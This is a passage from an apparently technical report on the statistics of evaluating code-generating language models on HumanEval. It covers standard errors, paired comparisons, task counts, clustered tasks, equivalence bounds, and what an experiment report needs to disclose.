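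The parts of real prompts interact too. Jadhav and colleagues tested all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency on HumanEval+ with five OpenAI models. When the prompt combined JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency, GPT-4o-mini scored 12.2 points lower than expected from their separate effects. The two GPT-4.1 models were resistant to this effect, and the reasoning model o3-mini scored higher when it had to use a structured format.

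They call the 12.2 points a three-way interaction, but their formula subtracts only the three separate effects, so a clash between just two of the instructions could produce the same number. The formula also combines five scores and counts the baseline twice, which makes its result noisier than a single score. Their smaller interactions, of around 3 points, are much less convincing for this reason.

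### How precise Li and Murr's scores are

The standard error of a score is the typical size of its error due to chance. For one attempt at each of *n* problems and a pass rate *p*, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error of Li and Murr's best score, 85.73% on 164 problems, is about 2.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 80% to 91%.

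Their older version of GPT-4 scored 82.68%, with a standard error of 3.0 points. The standard error of the difference is √(2.7² + 3.0²), or 4.0 points, which is larger than the difference. The interval for the newer version's advantage is about −5 to +11 points, so this comparison is weak evidence that the newer version programs better.

A paired comparison is more precise. The tester subtracts the two versions' results on each problem and averages the differences. Problems that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that two typical models scoring about 50% on HumanEval must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant without pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over many attempts lowers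 it to between 2 and 4.

Pairing alone would not be enough for a gap as small as Li and Murr's. With one attempt per problem, 3 points is a difference of five problems. Even if the newer version solved every problem the older one did and five more, an exact paired test would give a *p*-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

However, Li and Murr probably drew ten programs per problem. If so, the standard error of the higher score is between 1.0 and 2.6 points, depending on how the failures were spread across problems. Even with the most favourable spread for both versions, an unpaired difference would have to reach about 3.4 points to be significant, but theirs is 3.05.

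The answer changes if the question is only which version does better on HumanEval itself. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. For the fixed set, the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's answers. With ten independent programs per problem, the standard error of the difference would be at most 1.2 points. The newer version was therefore probably better on these 164 problems, but it is much less certain that it was better at short Python exercises in general.

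Differences in set-up add uncertainty that these formulas leave out. Kapoor and colleagues got 86.5% from the same June 2023 version that scored 82.68% for Li and Murr, a larger gap than Li and Murr found between the two versions they tested.

Plain scores for GPT-4 vary even more when the version and training stage also differ. OpenAI reported 67.0% for the base model, and *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists both 67% and 82% in the same table. Li and Murr's best plain score, 85.73%, is almost 19 points above OpenAI's, and Liu and colleagues' 88.4% is higher still. Li and Murr's score is less than 9 points below the 94.4% they quote for LATS and about 5 points below the 91.0% for Reflexion. Differences in version and set-up could easily account for gaps of that size.

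### How many tasks are enough

Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 questions, under favourable assumptions such as no randomness in the answers. Under more realistic assumptions from another of Miller's examples, an experiment with 400 tasks and five attempts at each can detect a difference of about 6 points. An interaction is a difference between two differences. If their errors are independent, its standard error is about 1.4 times that of either difference, so the smallest detectable interaction is about 8 points. Comparisons between old and new tasks are even less precise, because each group has only 200 tasks and the team can't pair tasks across the groups.

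These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole set. The loss of precision is greater for near-copies. On a maths test, scores from 100 problems built on 10 templates varied more than three times as much as scores from 100 problems built on 100 templates. If the team creates several new tasks by altering one old exercise, it should treat them as one group when it calculates the error.

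Small groups of tasks also need a different kind of interval. If a model fails all 40 tasks in a group, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 40 runs from 0% to about 9%.

### No difference, or not enough evidence

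A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that a condition has no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method for measuring whether changes to how a model is run affect the quality of its output. Some of that method's safeguards would also work here. In a null test, the team runs the same model with the same prompt twice and should find no difference. In a positive control, the team makes a change known to matter, such as removing the function signatures, and should detect the drop in score.

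The third safeguard is an equivalence bound, the largest difference the team would treat as unimportant. Suppose the bound is 5 points. If the interval for a prompt's effect runs from −4 to +4, the prompt makes no important difference. If it runs from −2 to +6, the result is inconclusive, because the effect could be zero or large enough to matter.

The table assumes that the tests are sound and that each difference is clear enough to interpret. Several patterns can appear together.

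| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Base models improve steadily with size on new tasks | The ability grows gradually and did not emerge with scale |
| Small base models stay near zero, then both the pass rate and a continuous measure jump beyond the forecast | Emergence with scale, at a size that might differ in another training run |
| A base model catches up with its post-trained version when it gets the general prompt | Post-training mostly brought out an existing ability |
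| A base model still fails with the general prompt, but its post-trained version succeeds | Cannot tell whether post-training added the ability until stronger elicitation also fails |
| The general prompt helps, and the rich prompt adds nothing more | The plain prompt hid some of the ability |
| Only the rich prompt helps | The model depends on the added information |
| Scores rise only when the model can run code | The model depends on feedback |
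| Scores are high on old tasks and low on equally hard new ones | Remembered solutions explain much of the old score |
| Nearly every score is close to 0% or 100% | Cannot tell, because the tasks are too hard or too easy |
| An interval includes both zero and an important difference | Cannot tell without more tasks or attempts |
| All the tasks are short functions | Cannot tell whether the ability is general |

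For others to check such conclusions, the report on the experiment must disclose:

- the exact model versions, who hosted them, and settings such as temperature and token limits
- the full text of every prompt, the wordings that the team rejected, and the number of trials each model got
- where the tasks came from, when they first appeared, and which ones the team excluded
- the number of attempts, the tools available and the scoring code
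- the result of every attempt at every problem, so that others can make paired comparisons
- the confidence intervals, and whether they apply to these tasks only or to similar tasks as well
- which analyses the team planned in advance, and any that found no effect
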